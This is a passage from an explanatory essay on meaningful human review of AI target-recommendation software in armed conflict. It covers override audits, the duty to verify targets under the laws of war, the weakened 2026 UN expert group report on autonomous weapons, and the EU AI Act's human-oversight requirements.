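To reconstruct what the reviewer saw, investigators need the sensor data from the operation, the software version and threshold, the age of each record, and every answer and when it was given. During the Geneva talks, a University of Nottingham representative defined traceability similarly, as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21.

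Logs also let an armed force count how often operators overrule the software. That count is hard to interpret without finding out whether the operators were right, because a fall in overrides could mean that the software has improved or that operators have stopped checking its output.

Operators may also have personal reasons not to object. Amoroso and colleagues cite an argument that an operator who overrules the machine and is wrong can expect personal blame, whereas one who accepts a harmful recommendation can blame the AI. They also quote an anonymous Israeli source who said that officers were judged by how many targets they generated. Auditors who examine only overrides add to this pressure, so they should examine accepted recommendations too.

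Auditors who check only the recommendations that operators rejected will miss any wrong ones that operators accepted. Suppose operators reject 100 of 1,000 recommendations and accept 900. Auditors check all 100 rejections and a random 90 of the acceptances, and find that three of the 90 were wrong. This suggests that operators accepted about 30 wrong recommendations, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 85.

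Establishing the truth is harder in war than in a hospital. Analysts can look for civilian casualties after a strike, but when an operator rejects a target, often nobody checks what was there. Auditors should therefore record "unknown" where they do not know, and credit reviewers for a careful decision even if later evidence shows it was wrong. No armed force appears to publish override figures of this kind.

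Investigations of civilian harm provide some of the missing answers. Under the December draft, states must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the laws of war. To prevent a repetition, investigators should correct the faulty record at its source and send urgent findings to those still planning strikes before the final report is finished. They should also examine strikes cancelled just in time, to learn which checks work from cases in which nobody was killed.

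Responsibility is harder to assign when many of the decisions are made before an operation. Santoro argues that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and that armed forces can apply the same distinctions to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then bear more responsibility than one who followed sound procedures.

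This could still leave twenty people with a small share of the blame and nobody responsible for preventing the error. Naming one person to answer for each decision made in advance would help. At the perimeter, the base commander could answer for the threshold, an intelligence officer for the age of the records, and a tester who had no part in buying the system for the trial results. If a farmer were shot because of a two-year-old entry, investigators would know to question the intelligence officer first.

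### What existing rules require

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the central treaty rules. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as schools.

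The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds them. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The protocol does not express doubt as a percentage. The United Kingdom, for example, interprets the presumption as applying only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. A walker with a correctly calculated 33% chance of being hostile, as in the earlier example, would surely leave substantial doubt, since two out of three such people are harmless. If software labels everyone above a threshold score "hostile", commanders who see only the label cannot tell whether the presumption applies. A commander also cannot make a person whose status is in doubt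 a lawful target by giving missed attackers a high weight in the formula for the white van.

What is feasible depends on the time available. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time from one that commanders create by expecting people to keep pace with the machine. A crew facing a missile has an inherent shortage, while officers working through a list of buildings usually have one that commanders created. Lack of time is a weak defence when commanders created the shortage. Faster software doesn't always solve an inherent shortage. In nuclear early warning, where a missile may arrive in under 30 minutes, Amoroso and colleagues argue that verifying an AI's alarm could take up the time gained by faster detection.

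The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Autonomous weapons must keep to the time and area that commanders intend, or else stop or prompt operators for further instructions. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not define "appropriate", so the advance controls that Santoro favours could satisfy it, but so could a very brief approval.

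The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Under the declaration, endorsing states should train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also test systems throughout their use, keep them auditable and be able to deactivate them. The declaration is not legally binding, and it has no body to check compliance.

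### The Geneva talks in 2026

Under the GGE's December 2025 draft, states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but the draft specified no measures and no way to tell whether one had worked. The clause was among those that states should follow "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, asked states to delete that phrase because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

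States instead weakened the text. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and 한겨레21 found that it no longer contained many of the safeguards in the June draft. States had removed:

- the requirement that they be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works
- the ban on using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require
- the limit on how many attacks a weapon can make by itself
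- the review of modifications that affect targeting

Delegates disagreed about whether these changes mattered. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, not a forecast of everything a weapon will do. The United States called the ban on unpredictable effects redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Türkiye said absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan's reply seems right, since a standard can set a tolerable failure rate without requiring perfection.

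*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats made intensive revisions in the last 15 hours of the talks. Austria complained publicly that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia told the same meeting that states should choose their own forms of human control.

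The final report also refers to "control and human judgement", where the June draft required "human judgement and control". The new order makes it less clear that a person must exercise the control. Pakistan had earlier explained that judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. A reviewer can have judgement without control, as the reviewers at Kenwood High School did.

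The group's chair told the preparatory meeting that the agreed text still included measures on accountability and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. He did not mention automation bias in his summary. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

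The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

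The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. Løvold's critical account from Geneva, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared at about 3:30 a.m. The Swiss presidency called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons or the software that recommends targets to people.

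### A required human who need not be effective

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover systems in which people only approve the machine's choices. The September report describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On a plain reading, this description excludes a targeting platform that cannot strike until someone clicks "approve", even if that person never looks at the evidence.

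In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari suggests that the new description of these systems might include sensors and analysis software that could supply data to an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the new wording requires only that they operate together, and the description depends on what a combination is capable of. States might then have to review that software under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. Sari notes that it is unclear whether states intended this.

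The table compares the main rules on whether an armed force could comply with them if a reviewer spent only 20 seconds on each planned target. The last column is an interpretation, because none of the texts mentions such a case.

| Rule | Binding on armed forces? | Applies to software that only recommends targets? | Would a 20-second approval comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Articles 50 and 57 | Yes, for its parties | Yes, as part of any attack | Not if a better check was feasible |
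| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for US forces | Not on a plain reading | Possibly, since it sets no minimum |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes | Possibly, if the reviewer had suitable training |
| UN expert group's 2026 report | No | Unclear | Possibly, since states removed several specific safeguards |

Article 57, the oldest of these rules, long predates such software, but it comes closest to requiring effective oversight because it concerns the quality of the verification and not just the presence of a person. It is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely learn what checks an armed force carried out or what else it could have done.

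The European Union's AI Act defines the human overseer's role more explicitly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but its high-risk category includes some police and border-control systems. The EU has postponed these duties, and they do not yet apply as of December 2026.

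Even naming automation bias in the AI Act may not make human reviewers effective. The duty to enable awareness of the bias falls mainly on the companies that provide the software. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this does not adequately address design and context as causes, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. A border guard who knows about automation bias may still approve alerts too quickly when 200 are waiting, and the software company does not control staffing.

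The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border-control work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.
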